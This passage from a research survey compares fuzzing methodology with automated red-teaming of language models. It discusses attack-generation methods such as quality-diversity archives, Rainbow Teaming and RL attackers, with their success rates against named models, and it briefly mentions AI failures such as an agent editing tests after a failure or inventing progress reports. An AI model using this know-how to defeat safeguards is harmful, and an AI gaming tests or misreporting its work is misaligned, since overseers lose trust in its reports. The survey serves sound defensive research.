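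The crash counts also distorted a comparison between AFL and AFLFast. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). The difference in the number of bugs was small, and its p-value of 0.066 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. AFLFast may well be slightly better at finding bugs, but the crash counts greatly exaggerated its advantage. A red team that compares attack methods by their success rates could make the same mistake.

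Rewarding new transitions didn't stop individual runs from missing bugs either. Every 24-hour run found bugs B, D and E, but none found all nine. Klees and colleagues suggest that a fuzzer might do better if it occasionally discarded some of its progress and started again from the seeds.

All these figures come from one program, and the inflation varies widely between programs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) started with 341,595 crash reports from many programs. Grouping them by type of crash and the top three functions on the call stack left 409 groups, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235 bugs. The automatic count was only 1.7 times the final one. But the engineers were removing duplicates, so they would probably not have recovered bugs that the automatic rule had wrongly merged.

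### Benchmarks with known bugs

*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) avoids having to sort crashes. It puts 118 real bugs, which programmers had already fixed, back into seven programs. A small check attached to each bug reports whether an input *reached* the faulty code and whether it *triggered* the bug. If the fault is a division by a number that could be zero, every input that leads to the division reaches the faulty code, but only inputs that make the number zero trigger the bug.

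This gives an exact count, but only of bugs that people have already found. A fuzzer that is good at finding overlooked kinds of bug may get little credit for it. Böhme and colleagues mention this survivorship bias as one reason to identify the bugs after the fuzzers have run.

Many researchers have not followed the advice to count bugs carefully. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024, *SoK*) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 61% used no standard benchmark and 63% used no statistical test. They also reran part of the evaluation of MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On three programs, MemLock found far more "unique" crashes than AFL but only three bugs to AFL's four. MemLock rewards inputs that produce deeper chains of function calls, which may make one bug look like many.

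Counting officially registered vulnerabilities doesn't solve the problem. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 vulnerability numbers claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had acknowledged only 43% of them. In one case, six numbers referred to the same bug. Researchers want to show that their fuzzers matter in practice, and they can easily raise the total by registering one bug several times.

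### Whether more coverage means more bugs

Fuzzers can't find bugs in code that they never run, so more coverage should help. Böhme and colleagues tested this with ten fuzzers on 24 programs, running each combination 20 times for 23 hours. Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found had a correlation of only 0.50. Where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on about 11% of programs.

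These results are compatible. The correlation of 0.91 is measured for each fuzzer over time, and a fuzzer that runs for longer will usually cover more code and find more bugs. The correlation of 0.50 is measured across different fuzzers on the same program.

Coverage also becomes less informative as a run goes on. In this experiment, the fuzzers reached most of the code they would ever cover within the first 15 minutes. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wei and colleagues in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Many bugs appear only when an unusual value reaches code that the fuzzer has already run many times.

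The definition of coverage matters too, because a measure that treats small differences as new can reward a search for producing variants. EcoFuzz, another AFL variant, is designed to find as many "paths" as possible, as AFL counts them. When Schloegel and colleagues tested it on three programs where it had found the most paths, it generally covered less code than AFL and AFLFast.

### Grouping crashes by their cause

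A crashing input usually makes the program run a lot of code that has nothing to do with the bug. The tool Igor (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reverses the usual aim of fuzzing by changing each input so that the program runs as little code as possible but still crashes. It then compares the shortened runs and groups similar ones. In the researchers' own test, Igor sorted 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs into 48 groups.

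*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. It turns each crash's call stack and error report into embeddings, adds these together and groups crashes whose sums are close. The table compares it with Igor and with Crashwalk, a stack-hashing tool, on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 bugs in 14 programs. *Purity* is high if groups rarely mix different bugs, and *inverse purity* is high if crashes from one bug stay together. The F-measure combines the two, and all three are averages over the programs.

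| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% | 72% |

GPTrace did best overall. Two thirds of Crashwalk's groups came from a single program, which had eight bugs. Igor's total of 40 groups is closer to the true number of bugs than GPTrace's 75, but Igor's purity score shows that many groups mixed different bugs. The number of groups is a poor test of a method because splitting some bugs and merging others can cancel out in the count.

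High purity doesn't guarantee that rare bugs keep their own groups either, because purity gives every crash equal weight. If a method put bug G's two crashes from cxxfilt into bug B's group, purity on that program would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. Herter and colleagues prefer fewer groups where the choice is close, arguing that an overlooked bug will probably turn up again after engineers have fixed the others. That is reasonable when a fuzzer runs continuously, but a team that reviews 100 transcripts once may not get another chance to find what it missed.

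Language models can also match a new crash report to older ones. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes models, trained on call stacks, that rank likely duplicates better than earlier methods. The next step is to test whether the better ranking saves developers time.

### Using new fixes to find duplicates

Klees and colleagues could only use fixes that programmers had already written. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write fixes as new crashes arrive. It then reruns the other crashing inputs on the repaired program and treats any that no longer crash as duplicates. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated security systems, the team's system produced 122 crashing inputs and used its 42 fixes to identify 65 of the inputs as duplicates.

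One case shows that even a correct fix doesn't settle what counts as one bug. The organisers had planted three bugs in a program that reads data files, all the same kind of length error, one each for reading the words "true", "false" and "null". The system had seen only the error with "true", but its fix corrected all three. Kim and colleagues conclude that deciding whether bugs are equivalent is "extremely subjective".

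A fix can also stop a crash without repairing its cause. One of the system's fixes caught the error and returned an empty result. Only one of 28 fixes was wrong for the planted bugs, which came with tests of the program's normal functions, but ten of 14 were wrong for other bugs, which had no such tests. A fix that removed a whole feature would stop every crash in that feature and make unrelated bugs look like duplicates. In the competition, though, the wrong fixes led the system to set aside three further crashing inputs, and all three were real duplicates.

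### Duplicate reports from many searchers

Duplicates waste the most time when different people investigate them separately. Wu (2025), in *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem*, studied 2,526 bug reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An automated system had already grouped the underlying crashes by type and by the function that crashed. Wu then grouped the reports by the fix that closed them and found 1,686 bugs, with 47% of the reports sharing their bug with at least one other. The same bug could look different depending on the input, timing, kernel version or error-checking tool.

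Some developers who saw only one of these forms wrote incomplete fixes. Duplicates can therefore be useful if a team groups them under one bug, since they show what the fix has to cover.

Wu's own tool reruns and compares crashes under matched conditions. It found 80% of duplicate pairs with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Even that rate can matter, because comparing 2,526 reports with one another involves about 3.2 million pairs, which would produce about 320 false matches.

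In 2026, language models made the problem worse by giving many people the same search tool. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, receives large numbers of AI-generated reports. Most are now of good quality, but some are duplicates because several people run the same tools, and each report takes hours or days to assess. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that anyone can now find possible flaws with a language model, so the difficult part is deciding which ones are real.

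If a hundred people run the same model on the same code, their searches are therefore not independent. Separate red teams that use the same model to write their attacks could have the same problem, even if no team has seen another's results.

Someone has to check and combine the findings before developers can use them. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

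New benchmarks still rely on rules like the stack hash. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, gives no credit for repeating a crash the model has already found. But it identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names, so a model can get credit twice for the same bug if it reaches the bug by two routes.

### Applying this to AI failures

Red teams could also keep attempts that produce new behaviour but no failure. If a prompt makes a model drop one of its usual warnings, the answer may be harmless, but a further change to the prompt might produce a harmful one.

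It is hard to decide what counts as new behaviour in a language model. Code has definite blocks and transitions, but a language model performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so an equivalent of code coverage would be almost complete after the first prompt. One proposed substitute, *neuron coverage*, counts the artificial neurons that at least one test input has strongly activated. But one neuron can take part in many unrelated behaviours, so activating another one doesn't necessarily mean the model has done anything new. Teams can also define coverage by topic or style, as archives of varied failures do, but then the result depends on the categories they choose.

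AI agents may be easier to treat like programs because they act in separate steps. A tool could record which action follows which and keep any prompt that produces a new pair, such as a failed test followed by an edit to the test file. This is untested here, and it would miss failures that involve no action, such as harmful advice. It would also keep many prompts that lead to new but harmless behavior. A fuzzer can discard harmless inputs quickly because crashes are easy to detect, but a red team often needs a person or another model to judge each answer.

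The "same fix" test is harder to apply to models. A developer could rerun old failures on each new version of a model, as Klees and colleagues did with cxxfilt. But those researchers could isolate individual fixes, while a round of training may change many behaviours at once. A closer equivalent would be to narrowly repair a copy of the model, for example by training it on corrected examples of one failure, and then rerun the other known failures. Any that disappear may share a cause with the repaired one.

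The team would also have to test the repaired model on ordinary tasks. A model that refuses every request would pass the rerun, just as removing a feature from a program stops the crashes in that feature.

Randomness is another complication, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt causes a failure 30% of the time, three runs will produce no failures 34% of the time (0.7³), even if nobody has fixed anything. With ten runs, this falls to about 3%. FuzzingBrain-Bench V1 excludes unreliable crashes by counting only those that occur in all three test runs, but a red team that used this rule would reject 97% of prompts with a 30% failure rate.

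The result would still depend on the repair. Training an agent never to edit tests might remove a different, though overlapping, group of failures than training it to report every failed test honestly. Two teams could therefore count different numbers of failure types in the same transcripts, so they would need to say which repairs they used.

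## Novelty search and archives of varied failures

A fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code, even if nothing crashes. *Novelty search* goes further: it rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones, whether or not it gets closer to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots. Each robot's score is

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours

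The distances compare what the robots did, not how they are built. The neighbours come from the current group of robots and from an archive of earlier ones that were highly novel when they appeared. With *k* = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbours are 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. The program makes altered copies of the highest scorers and tests those next. It checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

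### A maze with misleading dead ends

In the main experiment, a robot controlled by a small neural network had to find its way through a maze. An ordinary search favoured robots that finished closest to the exit. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so this search kept improving robots that drove into them. To do better, a robot first had to move away from the exit, which lowered its score.

Novelty search compared robots only by where they stopped. Once several robots had stopped in a dead end, another that stopped there received almost no reward. The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

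| Robots selected for | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average, while the ordinary search needed 56,334. On the harder maze, aiming for the exit worked no better than choosing robots at random.

In the three-cluster pool, greedy search finds real positives near A, whereas in the maze the score itself is misleading. Novelty search is therefore more relevant to red teaming, where an attempt that causes no failure can be a step towards one that does, as in fuzzing.

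### When it is too easy to be new

Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the harder maze. Novelty search now solved it in only five of 100 runs, and the ordinary search in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A robot could drive out into the empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about getting past walls.

Novelty search failed because robots could differ endlessly in trivial ways, not because it used too many measurements. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route, or 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant slowdown. They suggest that this worked because the neural networks started simple and grew gradually, so the search produced orderly routes before chaotic ones.

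Searching a chatbot for failures is more like searching the maze without its outer walls, because every question about a new subject produces an answer unlike the previous ones, and nearly all of these answers are harmless. A red team therefore has to reward harm as well as novelty. *Quality-diversity search* similarly looks for a collection of items that differ from one another and are each the best of their kind.

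### MAP-Elites: one winner per cell

The best-known method of this sort is *MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. Choose a score for how good an item is, and a few *descriptors*, the features that decide whether two items count as different.
2. Divide each descriptor into categories or ranges. Each combination is a *cell* in a grid, and each cell can store one item.
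3. Create some random items and put them in their cells. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick a stored item at random and make a changed copy of it, called a *mutation*.
5. Measure the copy's descriptors and its score. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, which is then lost.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a red team uses three topics and three styles, and an automated judge scores each of the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). The program starts with a plain question about health that scores 0.5 and a story about software that scores 0.2. Then it makes four mutations:

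- It turns the health question into a story about health, which scores only 0.3. The cell is empty, so the program keeps it.
- It changes the topic of that story to money. The new prompt scores 0.8 and goes into another empty cell.
- It changes the money story back into a health story, which scores 0.6 and replaces the one that scored 0.3.
- It rewords the money story. The new version scores 0.7, loses to the 0.8 already there, and is discarded.

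| | Plain question | Story | Claim of expertise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | 0.5 | 0.6 | empty |
| Money | empty | 0.8 | empty |
| Software | empty | 0.2 | empty |

A search that kept only its best prompt would have rejected the health story at 0.3 and lost the route to the money story at 0.8. Mouret and Clune cite experiments in which searching all the cells together produced better items in each cell than searching each cell separately.

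The grid can still miscount failure types. If the model drops its usual caution in any story, that one fault could fill the whole middle column. If the 0.8 prompt made the model invent an interest rate and the 0.7 prompt made it reveal a customer's details, the program has discarded the only example of a separate failure type.

Some cells may stay empty because the search never reaches them, or because nothing could fill them. In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) used MAP-Elites to write ordinary task prompts, with the numbers of worked examples and reasoning steps as descriptors. MAP-Elites covered more than 60% of the grid with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with six of 28 for random search. But on a logic task both methods covered exactly 20%, because only prompts without examples worked well. A prompt counted as good at 55% accuracy, which is a low standard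 because most of the tasks had two possible answers.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its grid combined ten categories of harm, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role play, so each finished archive held 100 prompts.

The method changes MAP-Elites in two ways. First, it chooses the target cell before making a mutation, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak, and has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit that cell. This keeps the model from neglecting whole categories. Second, instead of maximising a fixed score, it has another model compare the answers to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. Unlike attackers trained by reinforcement learning, the model that writes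 the prompts doesn't change during the search.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small models. The method did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and a version that only mutated prompts within their own cells. In a separate test with trivia questions, it filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for writing from scratch.

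Variety reduced the success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues used a filter that rejected any mutation too similar in wording to its parent, and the table shows the results without this filter. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts share, so a lower figure means more variety.

| | Successful prompts | Self-BLEU |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

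Without the filter, the search reused the same effective prompts in several cells, so a full grid of 100 successes could contain far fewer than 100 different attacks. The much more varied wording with the filter seems well worth losing seven percentage points of success.

The trade-off doesn't appear in every comparison between methods. Samvelyan and colleagues tested their method, Rainbow Teaming, on a list of 100 specific harmful requests against PAIR, in which one model repeatedly refines an attack after seeing the target's replies. With the same model writing the prompts for both methods, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11, and Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also more varied. Under a stricter classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only seven requests and PAIR on one.

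All these searches depend on automated judges because experts could not check so many prompts. In a cybersecurity test, an automated judge counted every prompt in the archives as a success, but human experts accepted only 80–94%. A team with 100 labels could use them to check each prompt in such an archive once.

### Keeping many prompts in each cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses the same kind of grid but removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It stores every prompt that scores above a threshold, so a strong prompt no longer replaces a weaker one that works differently. Dang, Ngo and Hy compared it with Rainbow Teaming on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

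On one of these, Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, where Rainbow Teaming's archive held 100. About 87–89% of RainbowPlus's prompts succeeded, compared with 54–64% of Rainbow Teaming's. Both scored about 0.84 for variety, but Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score from only the best prompt in each cell. The score shows that the 100 cells differed from one another, which the grid already encouraged, but not how many of the 10,418 prompts were variants.

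The comparison of success rates may also be unfair to Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus generated up to 20 candidates per round, which may have given it many more chances. Rainbow Teaming did much worse here than in its original tests, which used a model more than 20 times larger to generate the prompts. Against GPT-4.1 Nano, a stronger target, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of a standard set of harmful requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attacker, succeeded on 20.5%.

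### A grid of 625 cells

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used a much finer grid, with 25 steps for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and 25 for how much authority it claims. A language model placed each prompt on both scales. Two other models scored the answers for ten kinds of harm, and a cell counted as failing if its worst score was above 0.5.

Each method had 15,000 queries per target. TAP, like PAIR, uses a model to refine attacks, but it explores several branches of revisions at once. The table shows the number of cells filled, then the number that failed.

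| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 | 452 / 0 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 | 366 / 0 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 | 188 / 0 |

On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled the most cells and found the most failures, so there was no trade-off between variety and failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled many more cells than MAP-Elites, but only 18% of them failed, compared with 64% for MAP-Elites. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites covered 72% of the grid and found no failures. Coverage of the grid is therefore a poor measure of a red team's results unless it counts only failing cells.

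Munshi and colleagues call the 370 failing cells on Llama-3-8B distinct niches, but they also describe the model's whole map as a single region of failure. The number of failure types is probably closer to one than to 370, because neighbouring cells differ by only a twenty-fifth of a scale and one weakness could easily extend across hundreds of them. The grid has no axis for the kind of harm, so it can't show whether a cell's failure concerned fraud or self-harm.

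Shorter runs on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, found an average of 71 to 146 failing cells per model.

### Combining named strategies

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve combinations of named strategies instead of free text. The grid had six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. Findings are easy to interpret because each cell identifies the strategy and encoding that worked.

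The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. The program built its prompts from templates around one fixed request, so a prompt's strategy and encoding may have largely determined its length, making most cells impossible to fill. All six strategies succeeded against Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. Two succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, two against Gemini 2.0 Flash and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

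These results are weak evidence for the method. Mitra didn't run another search for comparison or test whether success fell as variety rose. The judge mainly checked for common refusal phrases, and misclassified an estimated 12% of a sample of 50 answers. It gave all of Claude's answers the same middling score, so the scores couldn't guide the search toward more promising prompts.

### An archive fills the boxes its designer imagined

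The main objection to these archives is that someone has to choose the descriptors. Mitra took the six strategies from attacks that earlier researchers had reported, so the search could find new combinations of them but not a new strategy. A grid of harm by style has no cell for an assistant that promises to work in the background and then invents progress reports. STAR's assignments limited human testers in the same way. A full grid therefore can't show that a model has no other failures.

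The choice of judge also limits what an archive can contain. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their ten-category judge with a standard toxicity classifier, the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier often missed harmful answers written in a neutral or technical tone.

The objection is weaker in one respect, because the designer chooses the topic and style but not the fault. A request for a story about money may produce a prompt that exposes a fault nobody expected. The archive would store that prompt if it scored well enough but would not mark the fault as new, so a person would have to notice it.

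Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest that even crude descriptors can work if they separate the right things. When they divided the harder maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, novelty search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. When they described robots by their distance from the exit instead, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots in different places could have the same description. But Lehman and Stanley knew in advance that location mattered, while a team looking for unknown failures doesn't know which feature will separate them.

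There is some evidence that filling known boxes also helps with failures outside them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on three others, where the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. This test was fairly easy, since the other archives came from the same search on the same grid and probably contained many variants of the training prompts. A new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate. More encouragingly, PAIR's success rate on the separate list of harmful requests fell from 14% to zero, although those requests may have overlapped with the grid's categories.

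A direct test would leave one known failure type out of both the starting prompts and the categories, and count how often the search found it anyway. None of these studies ran such a test.

### Letting the categories change

One way to answer the objection is to add categories as reviewers find new failures. An eleventh category of harm would add ten cells to Rainbow Teaming's grid, and the program would then look for that harm in every style. This doesn't help to find the first example of a new kind of failure, and the list of types in diversity-aware search has the same limit. Mouret and Clune describe a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and splits them during the search, which gives a finer map but adds no new descriptors. None of the red-teaming studies above tested a growing list.

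A program could also learn the descriptors, for example by training a model to summarise each item in a few numbers to use as the axes. Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) and Dang and colleagues (2025) both left this to future work, so their studies provide no evidence that it works for red teaming. Learned descriptors would probably have the same weakness as embeddings, which mostly capture subject and wording.

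A third option uses no grid. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) let groups of similar prompts, called *species*, form during the search. The program uses these species to decide which prompts to mutate next. The search started from 50 prompts and could test 2,000. Llama 3.1-8B both wrote the prompts and answered them, and a moderation tool scored the answers from 0 to 1.

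They measured similarity in two ways, by the distance between embeddings and by a model's estimate of whether each prompt implied the other. They also tried two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it resembles that species' best prompt. Under the chain rule, it can also join by resembling other members, so a series of intermediate prompts can link two very different prompts in the same species.

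| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species | Average score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

The figures are medians over ten runs, and the runs varied too much to show that the chain rule beats the leader rule. In every version with species, the top 50 prompts became less varied as their scores rose. More species didn't reliably prevent this.

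The two versions that scored 0.80 found very different things. With embeddings, 21 species had a best prompt scoring at least 0.9, and these covered 20 of the starting topics. With implication, almost all the grouped prompts belonged to one species. Another 70 prompts scoring at least 0.9 belonged to no species and covered only seven topics. Almost half of these 70 traced back to the same starting prompt.

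Species therefore remove the need to name categories in advance, but the designer still has to choose what counts as similar, and a poor choice can narrow the search in the same way a greedy search does. Shelar and Desell point out that their measures compare the text of prompts and don't establish that two prompts make the model behave differently. They also labelled topics using the 50 starting prompts, so their topic counts measure how well the search kept its original variety, but not whether it found a new kind of failure.

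## Automated red teams that repeat one attack

The archive methods above don't change the model that writes the prompts. Developers can also train that model, usually by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Training can make an attacker model far more successful, but the model often ends up writing almost the same attack every time, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

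### Why rewarding success favours one attack

A typical training step works like this:

1. The attacker writes a group of prompts, say 16, that all aim at the same harmful behaviour.
2. The target model answers each prompt.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.
4. The program adjusts the attacker so that prompts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

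In a popular version called GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), the size of each adjustment depends on the prompt's *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, even when the prompts are identical, so training does not penalize the attacker for repetition.

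Over many steps, the training tries to maximise the expected score:

Σ p(*x*) × r(*x*)

Here p(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*, and r(*x*) is how often *x* succeeds. Suppose the attacker knows three attacks, which succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Using them equally often gives an average success rate of 73%. Using only the best one gives 90%, which is the highest average any mixture can reach.

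Most programs also penalise the attacker for departing from the original model, mainly to keep its prompts readable. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal result of training with such a penalty:

p(*x*) ∝ p₀(*x*) × exp(r(*x*)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is the weight of the penalty. Take two attacks that the original model was equally likely to write, one of which succeeds ten percentage points more often. With β = 0.1, the trained attacker should use the better one 2.7 times as often as the other, so both survive. With β = 0.01, it should use the better one 22,000 times as often. A stronger penalty keeps more variety, but it also keeps the attacker closer to a model whose attacks may mostly fail.

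### Three training runs

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked the narrowing through three training runs of 24 attacker updates each. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open models. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. Its only reward was for successful attacks, with a weak penalty for departing from the original model. After every second attacker update, the program also trained the target to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

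To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours after every update, and compared their embeddings:

spread = average distance between attacks on the same behaviour now / the same average for the untrained attacker

A spread of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety is gone. The table also shows how often the attacker's first attempt at a behaviour succeeded against the original, untrained target.

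| Attacker updates | Run 1: spread / success | Run 2: spread / success | Run 3: spread / success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 / 4% | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% |
| 8 | 1.08 / 42% | 0.84 / 4% | 0.79 / 35% |
| 16 | 0.67 / 92% | 0.77 / 38% | 0.79 / 58% |
| 24 | 0.63 / 85% | 0.61 / 58% | 0.63 / 77% |

By the end, success had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points and the attacker's spread had fallen by 37–39%. But in run 1 the spread first jumped to 1.41 after the first update, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. A team that checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

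Part of the later decline comes from the attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and by the last update the average attack was 16% to 107% longer than at the start. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains about a fifth of the loss. The lengths were only roughly matched, because the group of longest attacks had no upper limit.

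Few of the attacks were outright copies, though the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95 rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%. Tava decided to stop after seeing that the spread had fallen below 0.75 in all three runs, so the final figures may look a little more conclusive than they are.

### Where the narrowing comes from

Training the target during the run might cause the narrowing, because the target learns to refuse all but a few attacks. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested this by comparing the original procedure with one version that never updated the target and another that halved the size of the attacker's training steps.

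| | Target updated | Target fixed | Half-size steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spread after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner when the target was fixed. Updating the target therefore seems to delay the narrowing, probably by making the attacker's most frequent attacks less rewarding, but by the end it made almost no difference. Smaller steps slowed both the narrowing and the gain in success.

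The delay may be shorter than it appears in the table. Each version ran only once. The three earlier runs also updated the target, and their spreads after 12 updates were 0.70 to 0.76, well below the 0.89 here. The updates were also small, with at most 96 examples each.

The reward is a more likely cause. Successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacker's attacks were overall, from the first update onward and at all 72 updates of the earlier runs. A new attack was also 10–15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. An attacker that copies its successes will therefore produce a narrower range of attacks. In the version with an updated target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7–16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11 and in 83–88% over the last four updates.

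Tava didn't try a different reward, so this explanation remains unproven. It is also unclear why some attacks had the advantage initially. The target may have had a real weakness, or the judge may have wrongly accepted attacks in a certain style. One model judged every attack, and no person checked its verdicts.

### Adding a bonus for being different

An obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for variety. Yun and colleagues describe how Hong and colleagues (2024) added a novelty bonus to the reward for success, and Tava notes that Beutel and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts. A simple bonus of this kind is

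score = success rate + *w* × (1 − similarity to the nearest earlier attack)

The table shows four candidates with invented numbers and *w* = 0.5.

| Candidate | Success rate | Similarity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat of a known attack | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Known attack, reworded | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| New kind of attack | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Harmless text on a new subject | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

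The bonus discourages exact repeats, but rewording an attack still scores higher than finding a new kind. Increasing *w* isn't a safe fix. At *w* = 2, the new kind of attack scores highest among the three that can succeed, with 2.0 against 1.9 for rewording, but the harmless text also scores 2.0.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried a diversity term. They trained Qwen3-8B on many different attack goals, then tested it on new ones. Without the diversity term, the best attacker succeeded on 29.4% of attempts at the new goals, compared with 20.9% before training. Its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, perhaps because each instruction to the attacker specified a goal, an example and a way to disguise the request, much as STAR's assignments steered human testers.

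Their diversity term penalised attacks that resembled a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one set-up, the attacker did slightly worse on familiar goals but better on unfamiliar ones, and its attacks were more varied than before training. When the researchers then added the same term to the set-up that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

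Padmakumar and colleagues ran each experiment once and always gave success and diversity equal weight, so other settings might avoid the collapse. They didn't have the computing time to try them.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, change the aim of the training. The attacker should write each prompt in proportion to its reward R(*x*):

p(*x*) = R(*x*)/Z

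where Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. If the rewards of the three attacks above are their success rates, the attacker should use them 41%, 36% and 23% of the time. Its average success would be 77% instead of 90%, but it would keep using all three.

The program trains the attacker by making this quantity as small as possible:

(log Z + log p(*x*) − log R(*x*))²

The training loss is zero when the attacker writes a prompt with exactly the target probability. If the attacker writes a prompt too often, training makes that prompt less likely, even if it always succeeds. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success does not correct for this overuse.

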